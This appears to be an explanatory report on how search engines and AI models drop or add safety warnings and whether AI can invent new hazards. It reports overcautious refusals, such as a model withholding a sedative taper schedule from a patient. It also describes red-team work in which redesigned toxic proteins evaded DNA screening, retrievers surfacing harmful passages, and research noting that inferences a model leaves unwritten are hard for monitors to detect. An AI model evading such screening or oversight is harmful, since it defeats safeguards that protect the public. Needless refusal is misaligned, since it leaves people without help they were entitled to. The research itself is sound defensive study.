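Opening the full page won't give readers a warning if its author never meant to include one. Illegal online pharmacies sell medicines without a prescription, some of them substandard or fake, and the owners work hard to rank well in search engines. *Search Engines and Generative Artificial Intelligence Integration* (2024) cites a study of several European countries in which up to a third of the links on results pages in the worst-affected regions were associated with illegal pharmacies. The article argues that search companies can effectively keep illegal sellers out of paid advertisements but seem to exercise little control over unpaid results.

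In one of the article's own tests, from July 2023, the generated text was safer than a link shown with it. The researchers asked Bing Chat, an early AI search tool, where to buy fentanyl online. It declined, explained that the drug was dangerous and offered to look for addiction treatment, but the first link under "Learn more" led to an illegal pharmacy.

Searches for suicide methods raise a similar problem, because some of the matching pages encourage suicide or compare methods without trying to prevent it. Among the web pages that Mendu and colleagues sorted, those that promoted self-inflicted harm were roughly as common as those that reported on it or advised against it. Search engines often place a crisis helpline above the results for such searches. This adds a warning even when the pages contain none, but it doesn't change their content.

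Shopping sites can create a hazard that nobody has written about. In 2017 journalists found that Amazon's automatic suggestions grouped goods that are dangerous in combination. Such software typically relies on what customers view or buy together, so no author considers the combination and can add a warning. Each item may have an accurate label, but a label usually covers only its own product.

Official advice can also be wrong and stay in circulation after its publisher withdraws it. During the First World War, British authorities recommended rhubarb leaves, which are poisonous, as a vegetable, and withdrew the advice after people fell ill. According to the usual account, the advice came back in the Second World War, when officials reused the old material. That material was intact, but the correction was elsewhere, and a person who finds an old document in full may not find the later one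 that withdraws it.

### Data voids

A search engine ranks pages relative to one another, so one comes first even if all of them are poor. This matters most in data voids, where little good material exists. Health departments and poison centres have published so much about bleach and ammonia that a careless page is unlikely to rank near the top. But a search for an unusual phrase may put a single enthusiast's post first, because hardly anyone else has used those words.

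Golebiewski and boyd describe manipulators who fill such gaps on purpose, but people can fill gaps about household hazards without meaning to. Someone who tries an odd mixture of cleaners, comes to no harm and writes about it may have produced the only page on the subject. Even if the author is sincere, the page may still be dangerous to a reader with asthma or a smaller bathroom.

In that situation a data void is worse than an empty result, because a user who finds one friendly recommendation may think the question is settled, when finding nothing would have given them some reason to hesitate.

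Google's banners for unreliable results leave the results in place underneath, and Robertson, Williams and colleagues found the banners to be extremely rare. Google's check of snippets against other pages also offers little protection here, because it needs several good pages that agree. Nayak of Google said that the check "doesn't establish something is trustworthy" and that it covers only the top results.

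### Search software that follows harmful requests

Better matching doesn't necessarily make search safer, because it also helps people looking for something harmful. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) tested six retrievers, the programs that select passages for a query. Two were older designs, and four were built on language models, a newer type that can often follow detailed instructions about what to find.

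Real harmful pages are difficult to collect, so BehnamGhader and colleagues had a language model write a passage for each of 520 harmful requests. They mixed these passages with text from Wikipedia and counted how often each retriever found the one that answered the request. The weakest retriever, an older design, ranked that passage first for 16% of the requests, and the best ranked it first for 61%. Each of the four newer retrievers ranked it in the top five for at least 78%.

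Retrievers that were good at finding answers to harmless trivia questions were generally also good at finding harmful passages for harmful queries. Two of the newer ones were built on safety-trained models, but little of that training seemed to carry over. One likely reason is that a retriever scores how well each passage fits the query and doesn't write a reply in which it could refuse. A harmful passage can fit a harmful query very well.

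In another test, BehnamGhader and colleagues took 50 of the requests and had a model write ten different passages for each. They then gave one of the newer retrievers queries that described a particular passage in more detail. The right passage had an average rank of about 2, where 0 is the top. A user who asks such a retriever for a specific variant of something harmful therefore has a good chance of getting it if the collection contains it.

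In these experiments, every request had a passage written to fit it, and the rest of the collection was Wikipedia text and passages written for other requests. The percentages therefore measure how well the programs match text to requests, not how much harmful material an ordinary web search would find. BehnamGhader and colleagues point out that retrievers may favour text written by language models. Web search engines have other defences, such as ranking trusted sites higher and removing some pages. A company that uses a retriever on its own documents may have none of these, and would depend on what those documents contain.

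### When the whole page is safer

In *Situating Search* (2022), a reply to proposals by Metzler and colleagues and others at Google, Shah and Bender urge designers to display sources prominently and avoid snippets without context. They argue that a list of results at least lets people ask where the results come from and what might be missing. But they don't think ordinary search is good enough, because it places misinformation next to credible pages and gives users little help in telling them apart.

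The penny challenge and the seizure list support their point about context, since both source pages contained the missing warning. In the first-aid study, the full pages would have given most readers an emergency number but still left many without other important instructions. Seeing the whole page does not help a customer of an illegal pharmacy, because that page is where the seller takes orders.

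When a page is bad, an extract may even be the safer format, because a search company can apply stricter rules to it. Google bans dangerous content from featured snippets, along with medical claims that contradict expert consensus. It finds violations partly through users' reports, so some people will see a bad snippet before Google removes it. Google says these policies don't apply to ordinary search listings, so it can remove a dangerous passage from the featured snippet and leave the page in the results below.

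## How does a warning get lost when a model writes the answer?

When a featured snippet leaves out a warning, the reader can still find it one click away on the source page. An answer from a model's stored knowledge has no source page where the reader could find a missing warning. The model may well have learned about the danger, but whether it mentions it depends on its training and on the wording of the question.

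### Facts and warnings in training

During pre-training, a page that starts with "Never mix" and goes on to name a gas teaches the model that this kind of warning and this kind of fact often occur close together, but that is only a tendency. When the model later answers a question *q* with the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(w₁ … wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

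Each factor is the probability of one word, given the question and everything written so far, and none refers to a page. A warning appears if its opening words are likely enough at some point in the answer. Otherwise, the fact can appear without it.

In an example from *Context Over Content* (2026), which tests automated judges of AI safety, Meta's Llama 3.3 correctly named the gas that bleach and ammonia give off and recommended being aware of such reactions. It never told the reader not to mix the two, or what the gas does to the lungs. GPT-4o-mini refused the same request and suggested asking the manufacturer or a safety professional, so it didn't give the specific warning either. The paper uses Llama's answer as a borderline case for the judges, so the example doesn't show how often models write such answers.

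### Recipes rarely mention toxicology

Some kinds of text about a substance include warnings, and others seldom do. Recipes seldom include them because cookbook authors only choose ingredients that are safe to eat. A model asked for a recipe tends to follow the style of recipes, which is probably why the PAK'nSAVE meal planner added a serving suggestion to a mixture of bleach and ammonia.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 pages mention a certain hazardous pair of products:

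| Kind of text | Pages | Share with a warning | Pages with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advice | 900 | 95% | 855 |
| Cleaning tips | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| Recipes and lists of steps | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| All pages | 1,000 | 88.8% | 888 |

Almost nine in ten pages carry the warning. Now suppose that a model first settles into one kind of text, *f*, and then includes a warning as often as texts of that kind do. The chance of a warning is

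P(warning | request) = Σ P(f | request) × P(warning | f)

where Σ means adding up over the three kinds. If someone asks whether the pair is safe to use, the model might write safety advice with a probability of 95%, a cleaning tip with 4% and a list of steps with 1%. The chance of a warning is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 92%. If someone asks for a list of steps, the three probabilities might be 5%, 15% and 80%, and the chance of a warning drops to about 15%. The model has learned from the same 1,000 pages in both cases.

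A search engine also ranks pages higher when they resemble the query, so searching for the steps would bring up more of the twenty lists. But a page of results usually mixes several kinds of text, and Google says it gives more weight to trustworthy sources on safety topics. The calculation also leaves out safety training, which can teach a model to add a warning to a recipe even though recipes rarely have one.

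### The man who replaced his table salt

A question about chemistry may have a similar effect. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. After reading about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, he had replaced it for three months with sodium bromide bought online. Too much bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations, a condition called bromism. The man's bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable at a check-up two weeks later.

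He told his doctors he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors think this probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. Someone writing about cleaning has little reason to warn readers against eating the substitute.

Before that, the man had looked for literature on cutting chloride out of his diet and was surprised to find only advice about sodium. This nearly empty result could have made him suspect that nobody recommended such a diet. He decided to try it on himself anyway, so an empty result does not always protect people.

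It isn't clear how much ChatGPT contributed. The doctors never saw the conversation, so they can't tell whether the answer included a warning or whether the man mentioned that he planned to eat the substance. They inferred only from the timing that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know, which they presume a medical professional would have done. The test shows that an old model could leave out the warning, but it doesn't show that this happened to the man.

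Later accounts have dropped some of these reservations. An article by UVA Health, an American hospital system with its own poison centre, reports that the man "was told" the replacement was a good choice, which the case report doesn't establish. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's service terms, under which its products are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Hardly anyone reads that warning before asking a question.

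The missing conversation is part of a wider problem, as Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*. When AI health advice harms someone, no record exists outside the company's platform, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. If the man had followed advice from a web page instead, his doctors could probably have looked up the page.

### What summaries leave out

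A model can also drop a caution that is in the text it was given. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for summaries that broadened the original conclusions by dropping the number or group that a finding applied to, putting a past result into the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

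In one example, the original conclusion was that certain weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses and the 26 weeks, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries had one after a simple request for a summary, and how many did after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

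| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Across all the abstracts, summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

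Any short text might have to broaden some claims, so they also compared the models' summaries of full articles with those medical experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models in this test (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as for the experts.

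Peters and Chin-Yee did not count warnings, and some of the changes they did count are harmless, such as writing that surgery "is associated" with less cancer instead of "was associated". But many safety warnings are qualifications of the kind the models dropped, such as which patients a finding applies to or how long a treatment lasted. The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Current models may do better, although most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones.

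### What training rewards

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that fine-tuning is partly responsible. In a common form, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters prefer confident answers that seem to apply to everyone, the model learns to leave out the hedges. They support this by noting that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models, but a single model is weak evidence. Anthropic trains Claude with related methods, so the outcome probably depends on what the raters reward.

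Even a reward that includes safety can discourage a warning. OpenAI's newer training multiplies a helpfulness score *h* by a safety score *s*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an answer without a warning scores 0.9 on both, for a reward of 0.81. Adding a warning raises *s* to 1 but lowers *h* to 0.8, because the longer answer is a little tedious. The reward is now 0.80, so training would slightly favour the answer without the warning. OpenAI's graders count explaining a risk as help, which makes this less likely in practice.

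Safety training can also remove useful information and leave the warning in place. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 medical scenarios in which good advice conflicts with a model's likely caution. In 22 pairs, the same case appears once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one pair, a patient who has taken a high dose of a sedative for years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus warned the patient about this in all five of its answers, listed signs of an emergency and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times.

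Two automated graders scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. Averaged over five models, answers to the patient's wording scored 0.38 higher than answers to the doctor's with one grader and 0.22 higher with the other. The models left out more for patients mainly on steps that safety training discourages. On other steps, such as confirming that a sudden stop is dangerous, the difference wasn't significant. The change of wording therefore seems to have affected warnings less than instructions.

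These results have some weaknesses. The two versions of a case also differed in clinical details, and the first grader was Claude Opus itself. The second grader found a gap of only 0.06 for Opus. Gringras chose the scenarios to produce this conflict, so they are weak evidence about everyday questions.

In medicine, omissions can be more dangerous than false statements. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a test that uses doctors' requests for a specialist's opinion and counts harm from doing nothing as well as from doing something wrong. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites more recent results from this test, covering 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Up to 24.6% of cases received advice that could cause severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Presumably only some of these omissions are missing warnings, and others are tests or treatments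 that a model should have recommended.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in models' answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) assembled 500 medical questions from popular online searches. In the spring of 2025, they asked 17 models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times and counted the answers with a disclaimer. The average share of answers with one fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 included no disclaimers.

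The trend depends on a few models. The figure for 2022 comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. If the 2024 average of 7.5% gives all nine models equal weight, Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for more than six of those percentage points. The figure for 2025 is more convincing, because all four models from that year included disclaimers in 2.1% of their answers or fewer.

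Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for models from 2023 to 1.05% for models from 2025. The 2025 figure apparently leaves out Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

The study's definition of a disclaimer matters even more than the number of models tested. A disclaimer had to state that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count, and presumably a warning that two drugs are dangerous together would not either. An answer could therefore contain many useful cautions and still count as having no disclaimer. According to Denecke and Gabarron (2026) in *But it sounded confident*, other researchers have reported disclaimers in about 70% to 100% of chatbots' health answers.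 Different definitions may explain part of the gap.

Disclaimer rates also varied by type of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Across all the models, the rate was 2.5% for medication and 4.8% for emergencies, where a mistake can do harm quickly. With images, however, models added disclaimers more often when the finding was serious.

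More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers with images. Sharma and colleagues argue that even a very accurate model can't replace professional advice, though a developer might reasonably think a better model needs fewer disclaimers. They couldn't determine what caused the decline, because companies don't publish how these features work. They also used programming interfaces, so they would have missed any standing notice shown only on a chatbot's website.

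### Where Google puts the warning

On a search page, the company also decides where a warning appears. *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a 2026 Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, found that the summary people first saw for a medical question had no disclaimer. They had to click "Show more" and read to the end to find, in smaller, lighter type, advice to consult a professional and a notice that the AI's answers might include mistakes. Health departments' pages about bleach, by contrast, put the warning first.

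Google did not deny this. Its spokesperson said that the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical attention "when appropriate". Such advice would be more useful than a line at the bottom because it can address the reader's own problem. But Hu and colleagues found medical safeguards in few of the AI Overviews they audited, though many of the questions may not have needed one.

The design affects many searches. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, analyzed 146 million results pages and found that 44.1% of medical queries brought up an AI Overview, according to Search Engine Journal. Schwartz reported in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* that some summaries on desktop computers lacked the "AI Overview" label in October 2026. A reader who doesn't know that software wrote the text has less reason to look for a disclaimer. Common Sense Media (2026), a group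 that assesses technology for families, found that Google reminds teenagers more often than adults that AI answers can be wrong.

### Do people take notice of disclaimers?

Moving the warning to the top might not help much if people ignore it. Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn, seven of them with a disclaimer. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 88% for those without. In one answer, the chatbot told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", then added that its advice was no substitute for a professional medical opinion. Most participants wanted a second opinion, but most also recognised the advice as wrong, so the disclaimer may have had little effect.

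The study can't isolate the effect of disclaimers, because the answers also differed in accuracy and tone and everyone saw them in the same order. It also recorded only what people said they would do. Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings specific to the symptom, with an action to take, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey by a high-school student, suggests that disclaimers can backfire. Some of the 52 participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The survey's ratings are hard to interpret, though, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated a disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the overall average of 3.25.

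A caution inside the answer can be just as empty. *Between Help and Harm*, which tested how models handle mental health crises, found that Grok 4 Fast often put a phrase such as "be careful" next to detailed instructions. A program that only checks for cautionary words would count those answers as containing a warning.

These findings weaken the case that fewer disclaimers mean less safety. A sentence about the model's lack of a medical licence gives the reader no information about the hazard, and people who see it under every answer probably stop reading it. The warnings on the bleach pages, however, name the products and the injury.

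### Warnings that the user did not ask for

Models can also supply a warning that no page would have given the user. Rutgers Health's *When a pregnant woman accidentally took the wrong medicine* describes a woman who swallowed her husband's antidepressant by mistake, asked an AI platform what to do and was told to call the poison helpline. Within minutes she was talking to a specialist, who took account of the drug and the stage of her pregnancy. This is a single case, reported by the institution that runs the poison centre. In the first-aid searches that Birkun and Gautam studied, by contrast, most extracts left out the emergency number.

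In tests, recent models made serious errors in a minority of their answers to medical questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three models. Major safety errors occurred in 3.3% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 6.0% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.0% from Grok 4.1. A smaller test on inflammation of the pancreas, *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, found some safety risk in 7 of 120 answers from five models, and clinicians rated all seven as low. GPT-5.4 Thinking had none in 24 answers. Both results suggest that the best models now give mostly safe answers to straightforward medical questions, though neither is a rate of missing warnings.

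*Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues, 2026) gave several chatbots identical complaints and found that medical disclaimers seemed to depend more on the platform than on how serious the complaint was. Craig Smollin, a medical director at the California Poison Control System, says in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that chatbots often start with good advice but can move on to unsafe answers when people rephrase a question.

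No large test of current models on household chemicals seems to exist. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) gives one example. A user uploads a photo of a chlorine-based disinfectant and an acidic toilet cleaner, gives the amounts on their labels and asks the model to follow the instructions. It is unclear whether the user wants to use one product or combine them, which would release chlorine. An ordinary model's reasoning moved towards a hazardous answer. A specially trained model asked whether the user meant to mix the products and warned that this could be extremely hazardous. When the user replied that they wanted only one, it gave the normal instructions. The warning came from the model, since neither label had to mention the other product. The developers chose this example to illustrate their method, and it doesn't show how often the method works.

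## Can a model produce dangerous instructions that nobody has written?

Language models can write dangerous instructions that exist nowhere else, as the PAK'nSAVE meal planner did with its recipe for a drink of bleach and ammonia. It is much less clear whether they can invent a hazard that works as intended, such as a new poison. People call both of these "novel", as well as old information in new words, so reports of novel AI output can mean very different things.

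### Three meanings of "novel"

A *restatement* gives known content in new words. When Llama 3.3 named the gas that bleach and ammonia give off, its sentence may have been new, but poison centres already publish the fact, and a search for the two products would find it along with a warning. A restatement can still do harm if it omits the warning or gathers into one clear list what a searcher would have had to collect from many pages.

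A *new combination* joins known items in a way that nobody has documented, so a search can find the items but not the combination. For example, chemists know what bleach and ammonia do when mixed, and cookbooks contain plenty of cold drinks, but presumably no page had presented that mixture as a drink.

A *working invention* is something that nobody has written down before and that does what its designer wanted. A search can only check whether it has been written down, so someone has to build or try it to find out whether it works. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The best models of late 2026 can therefore invent things that work, at least in harmless fields, and it is hard to argue that they only rearrange what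 people have written.

A failed search doesn't prove that nobody wrote the text. Excerpts from the book on chemical weapons that disappeared from search indexes are probably still in training data. If a model repeated a passage from it, a searcher could mistake the passage for the model's invention.

### Far more combinations than pages

Someone with *n* products can make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 different triples. For 100 household products, this gives

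pairs = 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

triples = 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700

Adding one product to a set of 100 creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new triples. A chemist who spent an hour on each of the original 161,700 triples and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 81 years. People have written about few of these combinations, and most are probably harmless and too uninteresting to mention.

Authors don't need a page for every combination, though, because a general rule can cover many. Washington's health department tells people not to mix bleach with ammonia, acids "or other cleaners". If all hundred products are cleaners and one of them is bleach, that rule covers 99 pairs and 4,851 triples.

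The reader still has to see that the rule applies. Someone who searches for two brand names may not find a page about bleach if neither brand is known for containing it. A model that has learned what the products contain could apply the rule to a pair that no page mentions, as the specially trained model did when it generated a question about a disinfectant and a toilet cleaner. The ability to combine known facts lets a model write a dangerous recipe or warn people about a mixture that no health department has thought of.

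### What an empty result tells the user

A search for an undocumented mixture usually returns near matches, such as pages about one or two of the products. These can be very useful. For example, if someone searches for three products including bleach and ammonia, warnings about that pair will probably appear near the top.

When a search finds nothing relevant, that is weak evidence that the idea is bad, because people are more likely to write up a good idea than a bad one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people think of 1,000 household mixtures, of which 100 are good ideas and 900 are bad. Web pages recommend 60% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones.

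| | Good ideas | Bad ideas | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mixtures | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A page recommends the mixture | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| No page recommends it | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

A user who searches for a mixture and finds no recommendation should lower the estimated chance that it is a good idea from 10% to 4.5%. If the user instead asks a model that writes instructions for all 1,000 mixtures, getting an answer doesn't change the estimate, because the model would have answered either way. The answer may even mislead a user who is used to search engines, where finding a recommendation raises the estimate to 57%.

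An empty search result is weaker evidence when the mixture is obscure. If people had written up only 1% of the good ideas and 0.1% of the bad ones, finding nothing would lower the chance that an idea is good from 10% to just 9.9%. Most of the 161,700 triples are probably this obscure. For these, an empty result protects people mainly by giving them no steps to follow. They have to work out the steps themselves or give up, and some will have second thoughts on the way. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide had no second thoughts, although his search for literature had found almost nothing.

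A model could restore the signal by declining to answer when it has no good basis for an answer. Models do this to some extent, but newer ones don't always do it more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions answered from stored knowledge. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, so its net score was about the same. Unlike those questions, a request for a recipe has no single right answer, so a model probably has less reason to notice that it is guessing.

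### Inferring facts from scattered documents

A developer who wants to keep a dangerous fact out of a model can delete every training document that states it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model could still work out a missing fact from hints in the remaining documents.

"Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024) used harmless facts to test whether a model can piece together information scattered across its training data. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the names of five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, with meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a single statement revealed very little. They then asked the model which country City 50337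 was in and what people there commonly eat. It answered correctly much more often than chance would explain, although no training document contained the answer.

Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in four other tasks. In one, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two. GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 of the documents in its prompt with the question, instead of training it on them, and didn't let it reason in writing. This suggests that the trained model had made the inference during training and wasn't recalling the documents and combining them when asked. They also found the ability unreliable, especially when a smaller model had to learn something complicated.

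Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots and then on examples of chatbots' behaviour. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced some of the examples, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model read that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When researchers later addressed the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

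These experiments show that deleting documents might not be enough to stop a model from recovering a dangerous fact, but none of them tested a dangerous fact, and they made the task easier than it would be with web data. The city experiment supplied about 5,000 consistent hints for each city. Hints about a dangerous procedure would be fewer, contradictory and scattered among billions of unrelated pages.

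If a search engine drops the one page that states a fact, users have to find the remaining hints one by one and see the connection themselves, whereas a model might make the connection for them. A model that reasons in writing can make the connection openly when someone asks the question, which gives a monitoring program a chance to notice. *Out-of-Context Abduction* points out that an inference the model makes without writing it down is much harder to detect.

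### Forty thousand predicted poisons

The best-known evidence that software can propose new hazards comes from a drug-design program. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to speak about possible misuse of AI. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the company had never considered such misuse before. Its program normally avoided toxic molecules, but for the talk the researchers made it search for them.

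In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria. They included the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data. They also included many unknown molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than publicly known chemical weapons. The researchers withheld the details of the method when they published the result in 2022, and according to Ekins, the journal's editor and reviewers cut more.

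The known weapons are arguably the most worrying part of the list. They were new to the program, and people already know that they work, so the program had evidently learned something real about toxicity. The unknown molecules are only predicted to be toxic. Nobody made them, and a toxicity model can easily be wrong about substances unlike those it was trained on. Even a correct prediction doesn't include instructions for producing the molecule, keeping it stable or handling it safely.

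*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable and adds that the world already has enough of them. This is a fair point about what an attacker needs, but a new hazard could also get past controls that recognise only known ones. A later study examined this problem with proteins.

### Why lists of known hazards miss new designs

Laboratories often order DNA from companies that make it to specification. The DNA encodes proteins, some of which are toxins or parts of viruses. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how companies check these orders. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews any match that is close enough. Companies also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

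The software is a kind of search engine, with the order as the query. It relies on dangerous sequences resembling ones already in the database. An order that matches nothing looks harmless and passes, whereas a cautious person searching at home would take an empty result as a reason to hesitate.

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft began testing that assumption. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and different chains can fold into similar shapes. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares redesigning a protein to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words and keeps the meaning. The researchers used freely available AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, then had DNA providers run the designs through their screening software. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins.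 The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) also developed patches for the screening software, and the companies using it began to install them before the paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, came out. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says this took ten months of quiet work and the patch went to DNA companies around the world. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a 2026 review, reports a detection rate of 97% after the patch. The remaining 3% is probably not a share of all 76,000 designs, because the improvement concerned those that seemed more likely to keep the original protein's function.

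Like the drug company, the researchers made nothing dangerous, so they didn't know whether any of the designs would work. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested the same approach in a laboratory with harmless proteins. A redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still not do the original's job. The tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it kept working and escaped detection, and checking the designs took a lot of time, skill and money. A later version of the abstract limits this conclusion to tools common in early 2024.

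In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the patched software a harder test. They cut the DNA for about 5,500 original and redesigned proteins into some 700,000 short pieces, because someone might order a gene in parts. Two of the four screening programs still detected the hazards reliably in pieces of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). US guidelines from 2024 asked for detection at 200 nucleotides and recommended 50 by October 2026. Of the remaining two programs, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

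The result looks somewhat better than it is because the test used only redesigned proteins that at least three of the four programs had caught as whole sequences. It couldn't show what happens to the designs they had missed. Wittmann and colleagues also warn that software of this kind will stop being effective if future tools can design working proteins with hardly any likeness to known ones. They found that current tools mostly can't.

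*Beyond sequence similarity*, an article from May 2026, therefore argues for screening by what a protein is likely to do and proposes starting with toxins as the easiest case. No such system was ready for use in July 2026, according to Wittmann and colleagues. Checks on customers remain useful in the meantime because they don't depend on recognising the sequence.

Consumer products have a simpler version of the same weakness. A filter that blocks a list of forbidden ingredients, such as the one Foodstuffs said it had built, can't catch two permitted items that are dangerous together unless someone has listed the pair, and a hundred products form 4,950 pairs. A model that checks each whole recipe before the user sees it might catch more, for the same reason that screening by function might.

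### Wrong instructions can still injure people

Sceptics are probably right that most harmful output from language models only restates what people have already written, and restatements of proven methods are likely to be more useful to an attacker than a model's own ideas. The laboratory study supports a related objection, that predicted hazards often do not work in practice. Invented instructions are also frequently wrong.

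These objections are strong when the user wants to cause harm. An attack with an invented poison fails unless the poison is toxic and someone can make it. Finding out which designs work takes time and skill that many attackers lack.

When the user means no harm, a model can produce dangerous instructions without any ability to invent things that work. It only has to write plausible instructions for combining substances that react badly, and a model that is worse at predicting how those substances react is more likely to do so. The meal planner's recipe was dangerous because it was wrong as a recipe. Someone who followed it to make a drink would have injured their lungs.

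Even rare errors add up when a system writes a great deal. At a hypothetical rate of one dangerous recipe in a thousand, the meal planner's 88,300 recipes would have included about 88 dangerous ones. As far as news reports show, the planner produced the alarming recipes for people who were trying to get them. Each recipe was also new, so the first person to follow it would also be the first to test it, whereas someone has usually cooked a cookbook recipe before the reader does.

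An attacker who knows this would check the instruction first, but someone cleaning a bathroom probably won't, especially if the answer looks the same as all the correct ones the chatbot has given them.

### How far models had come by late 2026

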